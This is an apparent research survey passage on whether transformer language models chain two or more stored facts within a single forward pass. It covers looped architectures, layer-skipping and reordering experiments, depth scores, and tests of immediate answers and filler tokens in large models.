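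The comparison has two weaknesses. The looped model has half as many layer weights, which may make it less likely to memorise. Also, the second pass can use a fact stored in the block only if the bridge entity arrives as a vector that the block can use to look up that fact.

### Sharing weights between two halves

Wang and colleagues tried an early version of this test. Their ordinary eight-layer model never achieved out-of-distribution composition, and they attributed the failure to depth-local storage. In an appendix, they had the upper four layers use the same weights as the lower four, a variant of the weight sharing in the older Universal Transformer. Out-of-distribution accuracy improved.

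Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, add that the model learned this slowly, with 12.6 two-hop training examples per atomic fact. This high ratio alone can't explain the improvement, because Wang and colleagues' ordinary models stayed at zero at every ratio they tried, including 18.

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, studied looping in more detail. Using a graph of the same size and keeping the same share of atomic facts out of the two-hop examples, they trained a four-layer block that ran one, two, four or eight times. With one pass, as in an ordinary four-layer transformer, the model failed completely on questions built from the set-aside facts. With more passes it learned to answer them, taking about 7,000 epochs (full readings of the training data) with two passes and about 2,000 with four.

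The more informative comparison is with an ordinary eight-layer transformer, which has the same depth as the block that runs twice. It stayed at zero on these questions however long it was trained, so extra depth without shared weights didn't help on this task.

The looped model learned in three phases, and the logit lens showed a matching change inside the model. In the first phase, the model memorised its training questions, and the answer was readable but the bridge entity often wasn't. In the second, it learned to answer new combinations of familiar facts. The bridge entity became readable and the answer followed at a greater effective depth, but only for familiar facts. In the third, which began only after near-perfect accuracy on the new combinations, the model started to chain the set-aside facts, and the same sequence appeared for them.

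An appendix explains the ordinary eight-layer model's failure differently. The bridge entity becomes readable around layer 5 for familiar questions, but only from about layer 7 for questions made of set-aside facts. In those questions, the answer never becomes readable. Kohli and colleagues infer that the model retrieves the first fact too late to use it.

This conflicts with an earlier finding by Wang and colleagues, whose model of the same size had the bridge entity by layer 5 on such questions. The two groups used different weight decay (0.01 and 0.1), which may have changed when the first hop finished. Either way, a late first hop can't be the whole explanation, since ordinary models also fail when only the second fact is unfamiliar.

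### A bridge entity in the wrong form

Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoLoop*, gave looped models a harder test. They built two graphs of 500 invented entities each, with none in common. The model learned all 5,000 atomic facts of each graph, but its 10,000 two-hop training examples came only from the first, so no entity from the second served as a bridge in training.

This is stricter than setting aside a random 5% of the facts in one graph, where each entity starts about 20 facts, so nearly every entity is also a bridge in some familiar example.

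Fu and colleagues ran the same block twice. After 3,000 epochs, the model correctly answered every training question, 71.1% of new questions about the first graph and 8.3% of questions about the second. To locate the problem, they read the model's prediction after the first pass. It was already correct for every atomic fact, but for only 8.8% of the two-hop training questions. The second pass raised that 8.8% to 100%, so the model was combining the facts in the second pass.

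The first pass had also found the bridge entity, giving it a probability of almost exactly 1 at the position of the first relation in both graphs. The block had learned the second fact and had a full pass left to look it up, but the model still failed on more than nine in ten questions about the second graph.

Fu and colleagues traced the failure to the form of the vector the block receives. When a question names an entity, the block receives that entity's input embedding, but in the second pass it receives the state the first pass produced. The average cosine similarity between this state and the bridge entity's embedding was 0.33 in the first graph and 0.27 in the second.

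They tested this explanation without retraining the model. Between the two passes, they changed the state at the position of the first relation:

new state = (1 − α) × old state + α × normalised embedding of the top-ranked token

The model itself produces the top-ranked token from the old state, so the experimenters don't supply the right entity. Accuracy on the second graph rose from 8.3% to 25.9% with α at 0.1, and accuracy on both graphs came close to 100% with α at about 0.5.

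The intervention did not change the stored facts, the number of layers or the order of the hops, so it is good evidence that the wrong form of a bridge entity can stop the second hop. But the mixture also weakens whatever else the old state contained, and some of the gain could come from reducing that interference.

The DiscoLoop architecture builds this correction into the model. After each pass except the last, it adds a weighted average of token embeddings to the state at every position, weighting each embedding by the model's predicted probability for that token. Fu and colleagues report near-perfect accuracy on both graphs. In a version with English sentences, DiscoLoop reached about 95% on the second graph, where the plain loop failed. On three-hop questions about the second graph, it reached roughly 65%, while the plain loop stayed near zero.

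The training curves show that a second pass doesn't force a model to reason in two steps. Early in training, both looped models memorised the two-hop training answers and could give them after one pass. Later, their accuracy after one pass fell sharply at the same time as their accuracy on new questions rose sharply.

### When two-hop examples are rare

Zhang and Chen used the same two-graph design but wrote the facts as short sentences in a small artificial language. They compared training the model to predict only the answer, as in most of the controlled studies, with training it to predict every token, as in language modeling.

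Neither kind worked for the plain loop, the ordinary eight-layer transformer or DiscoLoop. With two two-hop sentences for each atomic fact of the first graph, none of the three models ever answered more than 1.2% of the questions about the second graph correctly. With four sentences per fact, the plain loop trained only on answers reached 100% on new questions about the first graph, but its accuracy on the second never exceeded 7.2%.

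The next table compares the results for plain loops. Its ratios are the number of two-hop examples per atomic fact available for composition in training. The ratio for Kohli and colleagues is 7.2. Zhang and Chen give 6.8, the ratio with the set-aside facts included.

| Study | Two-hop examples per fact | What two-hop training leaves out | Out-of-distribution composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 12.6 | some facts | learned slowly |
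| Kohli and colleagues | 7.2 | some facts | learned late in training |
| Fu and colleagues | 2 | all entities of one graph | 8.3% |
| Zhang and Chen | 2 | all entities of one graph | at most 1.2% |
| Zhang and Chen | 4 | all entities of one graph | at most 7.2% |

Plain loops may need many two-hop examples, which would limit their use on natural text if such examples are rare. But the successful and unsuccessful studies differ in more than the ratio. In the unsuccessful ones, the test entities had never served as bridges, so the second pass had not been trained on their vectors. None of these studies reports the two-graph test at a ratio above 4. Running it at 7 or 12 would show which difference matters.

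#### Copying the first guess

Zhang and Chen trained DiscoLoop 32 times with feedback at every position, using two formats and various settings, but never reproduced its success on the second graph. Their models memorised the training answers in the first pass, and the second pass copied them. DiscoLoop makes this easy because it also feeds back the model's first prediction at the answer position. When Zhang and Chen replaced that feedback with the embedding of a wrong entity, the final answer became that entity on every test question.

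Zhang and Chen then removed the feedback at the answer position and kept it everywhere else. With this change, two runs in Fu and colleagues' original format reached 97% and 100% on the second graph. Zhang and Chen don't know which unreported training settings kept the original runs from copying.

In these two successful models, they also swapped the fed-back bridge entity for another one, and the answer changed to match the new entity on 94% and 99% of the questions about the second graph. This result shows the same kind of causal use as the swap of Texas for California in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but across a large set of questions instead of a single prompt, and in a very small model.

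#### The same entity with and without its embedding

Zhang and Chen's own looped models, called Baton, feed the bridge entity to the second pass as a token embedding. The models also prevent the answer position from reading an embedding of its own first prediction. When trained only on answers, the most reliable variant ended at 96% to 100% on the second graph in all six runs.

Zhang and Chen then trained the same variant without converting the first pass's state to an embedding. The second pass received that state directly, rescaled to the typical size of an embedding. Accuracy on the second graph ended at 3% or less, although the state still identified the right bridge entity on at least 99.9% of questions. The researchers had predicted this failure before running the test. This comparison is cleaner than the mixture experiment because the bridge entity enters through the same slot in both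 versions and only its form differs.

A usable form still wasn't enough when the model had to predict every token. The same Baton variant peaked at 78% accuracy on average, then fell to 49%. It still answered every atomic question about the second graph and usually found the right bridge entity. Writing the correct embedding into the slot by hand raised accuracy by at most 18 percentage points. The second hop itself had deteriorated, and Zhang and Chen leave the cause open.

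### More passes and longer chains

Depth matters more for longer chains. Kohli and colleagues trained looped models on a smaller graph, with 200 entities and 10 relations, and moved on to longer questions only when a model reached 95% on the current length. A block trained with eight passes learned chains of up to 16 hops. With more passes at test time, it could answer questions of up to 24 hops without further training. Blocks trained with four passes or fewer gained nothing from extra passes.

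Models with more passes got further through the training curriculum, so part of their advantage came from training on longer chains. When every model trained on chains of at most 12 hops, extra passes at test time let the six-pass model reach 14 hops and the eight-pass model reach 19.

Ordinary transformers with 8, 16 and 24 layers also learned longer chains as depth increased, but their chains were shorter than those learned by looped models of equal effective depth. None of the ordinary models could answer questions with more hops than those in training. Depth therefore limits how many hops a model can chain, but adding separate layers helps less than reusing the same ones.

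#### Passes are not steps

A four-layer block that learns 16 hops in eight passes must handle an average of two hops per pass if it resolves every hop, so the number of passes can't be used to count reasoning steps.

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, examined two kinds of looped model after training them on chains of up to 11 hops. In the first, the number of passes matches the length of the input. One fixed position holds the current entity and each pass applies the next relation, so each pass corresponds to one hop. The second follows the design of Kohli and colleagues, in which the number of passes does not depend on the input length. Successive entities become readable at successive relation positions, advancing by one or two positions per pass.

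The second model's chain is readable and also affects its answer. In 64 questions with 14 hops each, Liang and colleagues replaced the state at the fifth relation with one from a chain that started from a different entity. The model then gave the answer implied by the new entity in 73.4% of cases.

#### Too many passes

Extra passes eventually do harm, a problem that Kohli and colleagues call overthinking. They measured how far the score of the right answer exceeds that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. This margin grows over the first passes and then shrinks. Its peak is lower for longer chains, so beyond some length extra passes no longer help. Varying the number of passes at random during training slowed the decline.

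Liang and colleagues found a possible contributing factor in their second model, where an entity's state can go stale. One such state supported the next hop with a score of 0.65 when freshly computed but only 0.04 after further passes, although the logit lens still identified the right entity 97% of the time. Adding a single fixed direction to the stale vector raised the score to 0.70.

In this looped model, a bridge entity can also arrive too early and lose its usable form before the next hop begins. Running out of layers can't cause this failure, though it can cause the failure that follows a late first hop.

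#### Long chains that need few steps

Some apparent successes on long chains come from shortcuts. In an earlier version of their graph, Kohli and colleagues trained models on up to 40 hops, and the models did well on 80-hop questions. They then patched hidden states in a 60-hop question and found that the answer depended almost entirely on the last few relations.

This happens because several entities could lead to the same entity through one relation. Each such relation leaves fewer possible answers, so after enough of them the answer hardly depends on where the chain began. The researchers rebuilt the graph so that no relation leads from two different entities to the same one. All the results above on longer chains come from such graphs.

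Liang and colleagues describe a milder version in arithmetic. One of their tasks repeatedly multiplies a number by a given factor, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. If the factor is 10, then 3 and 8 both lead to 31, so a model doesn't need to tell them apart. On this task, their looped models correctly answered questions longer than those in training, while the logit lens recovered the early intermediate numbers only weakly. The lens may have missed some of them, but the task doesn't require the model to represent each one exactly.

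Real relations often merge entities in the same way. To name the home country of a song's performer, a model needs only enough information about the performer to determine the country. The first hop may therefore never produce one specific name, and a definition of compulsory stages that requires one would be too strict for such questions.

### Order, location and depth

The success of looping shows that the ordinary models didn't fail because they had to work in sequence. It doesn't show that a model could do without the sequence, because looping keeps the steps in order. The entity swaps indicate that looped models use the bridge entity when they answer unfamiliar questions. Memorised answers appear after one pass, which shows that a model doesn't have to go through the bridge entity for questions it has already seen.

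The best evidence that the location of stored facts matters is that a four-layer block run twice succeeded where eight separate layers failed. This supports the view that ordinary models fail partly because they store facts only at particular depths, but the two-graph tests show that removing this limit may not be enough. The second hop needs both access to the fact and a bridge vector that retrieves it.

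Lack of depth poorly explains the two-hop failures in these experiments. Eight ordinary layers were enough to chain familiar facts, and the looped models needed no greater effective depth to chain unfamiliar ones. Depth does become a limit when chains have many hops.

It is less clear how far this applies to large pretrained models. Back-patching resembles a partial second pass in a model that was never trained for one. Researchers could test whether the form of the copied state limits back-patching by decoding the bridge entity from the later layer and inserting that entity's input embedding into the lower layer instead. If form is the main obstacle, the embedding should correct more answers than the copied state does.

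Fu and colleagues pretrained language models of 440 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of ordinary text. DiscoLoop averaged 50.5 on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 49.3 for the plain loop. None of those benchmarks tests two-hop questions separately, so the small gain doesn't show that DiscoLoop is better at chaining facts.

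## Skipping and swapping layers, and measuring how much depth a question uses

The looped models were trained to run their layers in an unusual arrangement. A blunter test removes or reorders some layers of a finished model and checks which questions it still answers correctly. If each hop has its own fixed band of layers, and the model has no other way to reach the right answer, then putting the second band before the first should make it fail two-hop questions while still answering many single-hop questions. Longer chains should also need more layers.

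### Deleting a layer or swapping two neighbours

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers from pretrained models or swapped two adjacent layers, without retraining. The models had between 124 million and 6.9 billion parameters and came from families such as GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 3.2. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy in predicting the next token.

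Changes to the first and last layers did most of the damage. Deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic in every model, but deleting or moving middle layers did little harm. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* had similarly found, in an earlier deletion experiment, that only the first layer was crucial and that deleting any other hardly changed how well the model predicted text.

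Swaps did less harm than deletions, and the residual stream suggests why. Let h be the vector that enters a pair of neighbouring layers, and let f and g be what the two layers add to it. In the normal order, the pair produces

h + f(h) + g(h + f(h))

and after a swap it produces

h + g(h) + f(h + g(h))

After two layers are swapped, both still run and add something to h. The results of the two orders differ only because the layer that runs second also receives what the first has added. If f(h) and g(h) are small compared with h, this effect is usually small too. Deleting a layer, by contrast, removes its whole contribution. Lad and colleagues suggest that residual connections allow training to build many shallow sub-networks that work in parallel, so the model depends less on any one layer.

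Swapping adjacent layers is a poor test of whether one hop must precede another. In LLaMA 2 7B, the answer first becomes readable with Patchscopes about seven layers later than the bridge entity does, on average. If those readings are roughly right, swapping two adjacent layers can't put the second hop before the first.

The choice of text also makes multi-hop failures hard to see. Lad and colleagues measured the effects on a million tokens from a general text collection, where most words need no chain of facts. If one token in a hundred needed two lookups and a swap made the model get all of them wrong, accuracy would fall by only one percentage point. The three benchmarks they added, HellaSwag, ARC-Easy and LAMBADA, test common sense, science questions and word prediction, and none isolates multi-hop questions.

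Lad and colleagues propose that models work in four ordered stages. Early layers join pieces of words into units, middle layers build features of the context, later layers turn those features into candidate words, and the last layers suppress unlikely candidates. The boundaries are approximate, and several stages may share a layer. These stages are not hops, because a model could go through all four for every token it predicts, whether or not the token depends on a bridge entity.

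### Reordering the whole middle of a network

A larger disturbance can reverse the order of distant layers. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) kept the first and last few layers of a model in place and changed all the layers between them, again without retraining. They worked mainly with LLaMA 2 7B and gradually widened the block of changed layers. They scored each version on five benchmarks, scaled so that 0 matches guessing and 1 matches the intact model. The table orders the treatments by median score.

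| Treatment of the middle layers | Rank, from least to most harmful |
|---|---|
| Run them all in parallel, average the outputs, and do this three times in a row | 1 |
| Run them in random order | 2 |
| Run them in reverse order | 3 |
| Run them all in parallel once and average the outputs | 4 |
| Skip them | 5 |
| Replace each of them with a copy of the centre layer | 6 |

Copying the centre layer hurt performance by far the most, so the middle layers can't all be doing the same thing. But running them in random or reverse order still worked better than skipping them, so they help even in the wrong order.

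Scores fell gradually as the block of reordered layers grew. If every answer depended on two particular middle layers running in their trained order, reversing the block would have eliminated all the correct answers, and shuffling it randomly would have eliminated half. If an answer depended on four layers in order, only one shuffle in 24 would have preserved it. The gradual decline rules out a strict dependence on layer order for most of what these benchmarks measure, but most of their questions probably don't require a chain of facts.

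Under most treatments, scores fell fastest on two reasoning benchmarks, GSM8K (school-level maths word problems) and ARC (science exam questions), and held up better on tests of common sense such as HellaSwag. When the layers ran in parallel, GSM8K was the only benchmark on which performance didn't decline gradually. Sun and colleagues consider this consistent with some order-dependent reasoning inside a single pass.

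The length of the answers could explain part of the difference. If a disturbance ruins 2% of tokens, a one-token answer is unaffected 98% of the time, but a worked solution of 100 tokens is unaffected only about 13% of the time. A model that writes its working on GSM8K also passes results from one step to the next as text, so those steps don't depend on the order of its layers. In one example from Sun and colleagues, the model with parallel layers set up the right calculations for a clothes purchase but multiplied $16.50 by 3 and got $50.50. Multiplication may take several dependent operations, so this error is some evidence that layer order matters within a pass, though not that hops need separate bands.

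Long answers can't explain the decline on ARC, where the model only has to choose an option. Those questions may be harder for the model, so that it scores the right option only slightly above the others and a small disturbance is enough to change its choice.

A fairer comparison would test two-hop questions against the single-hop questions that make them up. Suppose that after reversal a model still answers 70% of the single-hop questions correctly. If the two hops failed independently, it should answer about 49% of the two-hop questions correctly. Only a lower figure would suggest that the order of the hops mattered.

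Sun and colleagues' experiments with running layers in parallel seem to show that access to other layers' outputs matters more than the trained order. The model did better with layers in reverse order, where each layer still receives the output of the one run before it, than with layers in parallel, where no layer receives another's output. Repeating the parallel block also helped, and the best number of repetitions grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers in the block.

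But averaging may explain this. If each layer's output includes the layer's input, as it normally does, averaging M outputs shrinks each layer's own contribution to 1/M of its usual size. Repeating the block about M times would bring each contribution back to about its usual size, even if no layer depended on another's result.

Sensitivity to layer changes also varies by model family. Mistral 7B behaved much like LLaMA 2 7B, but Pythia 6.9B was more sensitive, especially to changes in layer order. In both Pythia 6.9B and LLaMA 2 7B, the bridge entity becomes readable before the answer on average, so this sequence does not predict how well a model performs when its layers are reordered.

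### The weaker second half

One can also test whether longer chains need more layers by keeping the layers in order and measuring which ones a question uses. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) does this for several Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models. Its most detailed results come from the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B on ten GSM8K problems.

They first measured the size of each layer's contribution relative to the residual stream it adds to. This ratio dropped sharply around the middle of the network and rose again only in the last few layers. They then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half changed these contributions much less than skipping one in the first half, but affected the predicted token about as much.

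In another version of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and looked for effects at later ones. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect, except for a few near the top. They conclude that the second-half layers mostly refine the prediction of the current token and don't compute intermediate results for later use.

This leaves enough room for two hops. In the closely related LLaMA 3 70B, the average layers at which Biran and colleagues could read the bridge entity and the answer are both in the lower half. The model could run the hops in sequence there and use the upper half to determine the wording of its answer.

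The division between halves isn't universal either. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers appeared to work largely independently, and the model began combining information across tokens only around layer 40.

### Does the depth score rise with the number of hops?

To compare questions of different lengths, Csordás and colleagues reduced the effects of skipping layers to a single number, the depth score:

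d = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l)

Here l is the layer number, and e(l) is the average effect that skipping layer l has on the layers above it at later tokens. The score is the average layer number, weighted by e(l). If layers 1 to 40 had equal effects and all other layers had none, the score would be 20.5.

They computed the score for 20 random questions at each number of hops in MQuAKE, and for 20 at each difficulty level of MATH, a set of complex maths problems. The score did not increase with the number of hops or with difficulty.

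In individual prompts, Csordás and colleagues also replaced the state of one token at one layer with an average state that carries no information about the question. In an arithmetic problem with several steps, every number mattered until about the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, and numbers needed for later steps stayed important no longer than the others. Csordás and colleagues take this as a sign that the model isn't composing intermediate results. They say the result for a two-hop question is less clear.

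The flat depth score is evidence against the idea that each additional hop uses a new, higher band of layers, but it is weaker evidence against chaining itself. If a second hop made layers 30 to 32 twice as influential in the example above, the score would rise only from 20.5 to 21.2, a shift that would be easy to miss with 20 questions in each group.

The score may also miss the last hop, because it counts only effects on later tokens. In the Imagine question, the model has to find Ono at the last token of the prompt. Once it has output "Yoko", the next position can read that word directly and doesn't need the hidden state that produced it. The score could miss intermediate hops at the same position for the same reason.

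Finally, Csordás and colleagues drew their questions at random and don't report selecting ones that the model answers correctly. If a model is guessing on four-hop questions, there is no reason to expect it to use more layers for them.

In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) extended the comparison to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They defined effective depth in three ways, all meant to locate the layer where a model stops building features and starts refining its prediction. The first is the layer where updates begin to reinforce the residual stream instead of partly erasing it. The other two use the logit lens to find the layer where the intermediate prediction starts to resemble the final one.

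By the first definition, the 64-layer Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct had an effective depth of 43 on HellaSwag, 46 on GSM8K and 43 on AIME, a set of competition problems. Versions trained to write long chains of thought used no more of their depth than the others, which suggests their advantage comes from writing more text rather than doing more in each pass.

On GSM8K, the logit-lens definitions put the same 32B model at layers 58 and 60, and one 1.5B model at layers 1 and 23. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that these measures are somewhat unstable. None of their tasks controls the number of hops, so the results can't show whether an extra hop takes extra layers.

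### Family stories with two to ten hops

In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) suspected that such studies missed differences because they defined difficulty loosely and averaged over many tokens. Their own test used short stories about family relations. In one, Michael has a son, John, who has a sister, Elizabeth. The prompt ends with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", and the correct next word is "daughter". The stories contain two to ten relations, and every answer is a single token.

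This let them examine the state at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to commit to an answer. Hu and colleagues had averaged over all the answer tokens, many of which require little reasoning. If one token in ten depends on a long chain of reasoning and the model resolves it five layers later than usual, the average rises by only half a layer.

Curth and colleagues describe the depth score as an average over answer tokens too. But Csordás and colleagues took the largest effect across later tokens before averaging over layers, so easy tokens are less likely to explain their flat result.

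#### Pretrained models

Curth and colleagues used the logit lens and found some evidence that harder stories take more layers. In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-Reasoning, the right answer appeared several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. In most smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for every length, but these models did poorly on the task.

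A patching experiment tracked how information moved between tokens. The researchers changed one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", and then restored the original state at a single token and layer. If restoring the changed word's state brought back the original answer, the model had not yet moved all the necessary information from that word to other tokens. If restoring the last token's state brought back the original answer, the information had already reached that token.

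In longer stories, information generally left the changed word at lower layers. It also tended to reach the last token at lower layers in stories that originally contained only brothers and sisters, but not in more varied ones. Curth and colleagues interpret the earlier start as evidence that models use more depth for longer chains. If hops had to follow a fixed sequence of layers, the extra hops would instead finish in higher layers. The relations also reached the last token in no consistent order, except that the last relation arrived last in most models.

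#### Fine-tuned models

Curth and colleagues then trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories in two ways. One method changed only the attention weights, using LoRA, which restricts how much the weights can change, and the other changed all the weights. Both methods produced models that could solve new stories of the lengths used in training. The table compares models trained on two to ten hops.

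| | Attention weights only | All weights |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer emerge at higher layers for longer chains? | No | Yes, especially in larger models |
| Do longer chains use more layers to combine information across tokens? | Yes | Yes, with many more layers in use overall |
| Performance on 11 to 15 hops | Maintained | Worse |
| General language ability | Kept | Lost |

The models with limited training solved chains of up to 15 hops, and the answer emerged at similar depths whatever the length. This is evidence against each hop needing its own band of layers, since the answers to the longest chains should then have emerged in much later layers. However, the longer stories contain many brothers and sisters, and adding a sibling to a chain usually leaves the answer unchanged, so a 15-hop story may need far fewer than 15 steps.

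In the models with all weights trained, the last relation in the story reached the final token first and the first relation reached it last. This is possible because family relations can combine in the middle of a chain. A son's brother is normally also a son, whoever the parent is, so a model can merge the two relations before it handles the start of the story. A model can't do this with two separately stored facts, like those in the Imagine question. The prompt also contains all the family relations, so the task doesn't test whether a fact is stored in a layer that the second hop can use.

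### A timetable or a short path

Some training does lead models to use higher layers for later steps. Yao, Du and colleagues found that in small models trained on invented facts, successive entities depended on successively higher layers. Csordás and colleagues found a similar pattern in small models they trained from scratch on arithmetic. But when they fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic, its use of layers changed only marginally.

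Curth and colleagues suggest that the need to preserve general language ability limits which layers a model can use for longer chains. If so, a timetable may be a specialised solution that models learn when they are trained to do little else.

Large pretrained models don't show most of the effects expected from a strict timetable. The depth score doesn't rise with the number of hops, and relations don't reach the last token in a fixed order. *Layer-Order Inversion* reports that the answer to a longer chain can become decodable before the bridge entities.

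These results don't exclude a short serial path. Two lookups may need only a few of a model's 80 layers, and those layers may differ from question to question. Averages would then hide the path, and swapping adjacent layers would usually leave it intact because the two lookups are further apart. Shuffling the middle layers would break the path on some questions but not on others, so average scores would fall gradually, as they would if most questions needed no serial path.

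A more direct test would be to find the layers that perform each hop on a particular question and reverse the order of only those layers. To separate the effect of order from general damage to the model, researchers would have to check that it could still answer each hop on its own. If it then got the two-hop question wrong, it probably needed the second lookup to follow the first. If it still answered correctly, it had another way to reach the answer, or other layers could do the same work.

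## Testing large models that must answer at once

Removing or reordering layers requires access to a model's weights, which companies don't publish for many of their strongest models. But anyone who can use such a model can ask it a two-hop question, demand an immediate answer and check whether it is right. If no shortcut leads to that answer, a correct reply shows that the model completed both hops before it wrote anything.

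A wrong reply is less informative, because a model can fail for many reasons besides being unable to chain facts. Press and colleagues (2023) isolated one kind of failure with the compositionality gap, the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong although it can answer both single-hop questions. In the models of that time, which had up to 175 billion parameters, the gap did not shrink with size.

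### What counts as an immediate answer

Balesni and colleagues ran a newer version of this test on 19 large models, alongside their experiments with invented facts. They used Biran and colleagues' questions about real entities, such as "Who is the founder of the record label of The Centurians?", and told the models to reply with a single noun phrase and no reasoning.

The format matters because the model generates each token in a separate forward pass. If the reply begins with the founder's name, the model has to produce that name in one pass, whereas beginning with "The answer is" gives it three more passes first, even though those words contain no intermediate result. Balesni and colleagues left out reasoning models, which companies train to write a long chain of thought before answering, because testers can't always switch that off.

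When the models knew each fact separately, they did better on the combined question if they wrote out the intermediate step. The difference may be narrowing as models grow, but the comparison between models is rough because each model is scored only on facts it knows, so a larger model is probably tested on more obscure questions.

Shortcuts are a bigger problem, because they can look convincingly like two-hop reasoning. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, the pretraining data for some small models included texts that gave the birthday of a person's friend without naming the friend. Depending on the format, GPT-2 models then correctly answered 54% to 76% of two-hop questions about people whose questions they had not seen in fine-tuning. For people who had never appeared in such texts, accuracy was 1% to 2%.

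The models more likely learned associations specific to the people in the first group than learned to chain facts, and this is also the paper's preferred explanation. A tester who looked only at that group might conclude otherwise. Extra depth didn't help with the second group either. Without the additional texts, accuracy stayed at 1% from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Large, which have 12 and 36 layers in their standard designs.

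### Bridges that are countries and bridges that are years

A tester using real facts can't control what was in a model's training data, but can choose questions whose answers probably never appeared there alongside the starting entity. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) built the SOCRATES dataset this way in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* They excluded questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training. They also removed questions that a model might answer by guessing or by using only part of the question.

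This also guards against memorised answers that tests with incomplete prompts can miss. For example, SOCRATES would exclude the "Imagine" question because texts mention "Imagine" and Yoko Ono together. Some shortcuts could remain, since outsiders can't search the full training data of a closed model.

The measure is latent composability, the share of two-hop questions that a model answers correctly without written steps, counting only questions whose individual facts it knows. For the best models, this share reached 80% when the bridge entity was a country but only 5% when it was a year. The paper's introduction lists GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024, among the best models of the time.

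A shortage of layers can't explain this gap by itself, because a model has the same number of layers for both kinds of question. It could explain the gap only if the model identified years in much later layers than countries, or if a lookup that starts from a year took many more layers than one that starts from a country. Both are possible, but accuracy can't confirm either.

Other explanations don't depend on depth. Small models trained on invented facts could use a fact in the second hop only after training on two-hop examples that included it. Ordinary text may contain more such examples for countries, because writers often refer to a country through a person, a company or a city and then mention its capital or language. They have less reason to refer to a year indirectly and then state another fact about it.

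A country may also be easier to identify from partial evidence than a birth year. An Italian-sounding name makes Italy likely before the model has retrieved anything about the person, but it is little help in guessing when they were born. If this explains the high score, some of the 80% comes from a first hop that narrows the options without retrieving a specific fact.

Researchers could test the depth explanation by decoding the bridge entity in an open model on both kinds of question. If years appear at about the same layers as countries and the model still fails, the first hop isn't finishing too late for the second. If years appear ten layers later than countries, depth becomes a much more plausible cause.

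### Chains that pass through a number

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, extended the test to longer chains of natural facts in *Recent LLMs Can Do 2-Hop and 3-Hop Latent (No-CoT) Reasoning* (2026). Natural facts are real facts that a model learned in ordinary training.

A number can connect two natural facts that are otherwise unrelated. For example, a question might ask which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Both facts probably appear many times in a large model's training data, but few texts are likely to connect Tesla with radon. A random guess among the 118 elements would be right less than 1% of the time.

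Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, answered 60% of Greenblatt's two-hop questions and 34% of his three-hop questions. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, scored 31% and 7%. These scores come from prompts with meaningless text between the question and the answer. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that this text, a count up to 300, raised Gemini 3 Pro's three-hop score from 18% to 34%.

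The drop from two hops to three is about what one would expect if a model had the same chance of success each time it joined two facts. A two-hop question requires one join and a three-hop question requires two. If Gemini 3 Pro made each join correctly 60% of the time, it would answer 36% of three-hop questions, close to the 34% it scored. The same calculation gives about 10% for Opus 4, which scored 7%.

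This is only a rough check, because the scores also include errors on single facts. But it doesn't suggest that the models suddenly run out of layers at the third hop. Scores could still fall sharply on longer chains.

### Filler tokens

Filler tokens are meaningless text, such as dots or numbers counting up from 1. Like any extra tokens, they add positions but no layers. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) concludes that they allow more parallel computation but not more serial steps. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that fixed-depth transformers with a polynomial amount of padding can compute only what constant-depth circuits can.

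The extra rounds of addition inside attention change little. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* calculates an upper bound on the longest chain of elementary operations:

depth ≤ 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens. Lengthening a prompt from 100 to 400 tokens raises this bound from about 11,455 to 11,495, or by roughly a third of one percent. If the length of the longest chain were all that limited a model, filler should make almost no difference.

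In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found that replacing a commercial model's chain of thought with dots brought no benefit. Newer models behave differently. Brauer and colleagues tested four open-weight models on multi-step tasks, with filler placed between the question and the answer. The table shows accuracy without and with filler for three of the models.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | Kimi K2 (July 2025) | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) |
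|---|---|---|---|
| Recall one number and add another | 54% → 72% | – | – |
| Recall two numbers and add them | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% | 39% → 48% |
| Recall a name and pick out a letter | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% | – |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31.1% → 61.0% | 18.4% → 36.4% | 31% → 46% |

To answer one question in the first row, a model must add 93 to the age at which Mozart died. In the third row, a model might have to give the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. Kimi K2.5 is a reasoning model, so Brauer and colleagues suppressed its written reasoning by supplying an empty reasoning section.

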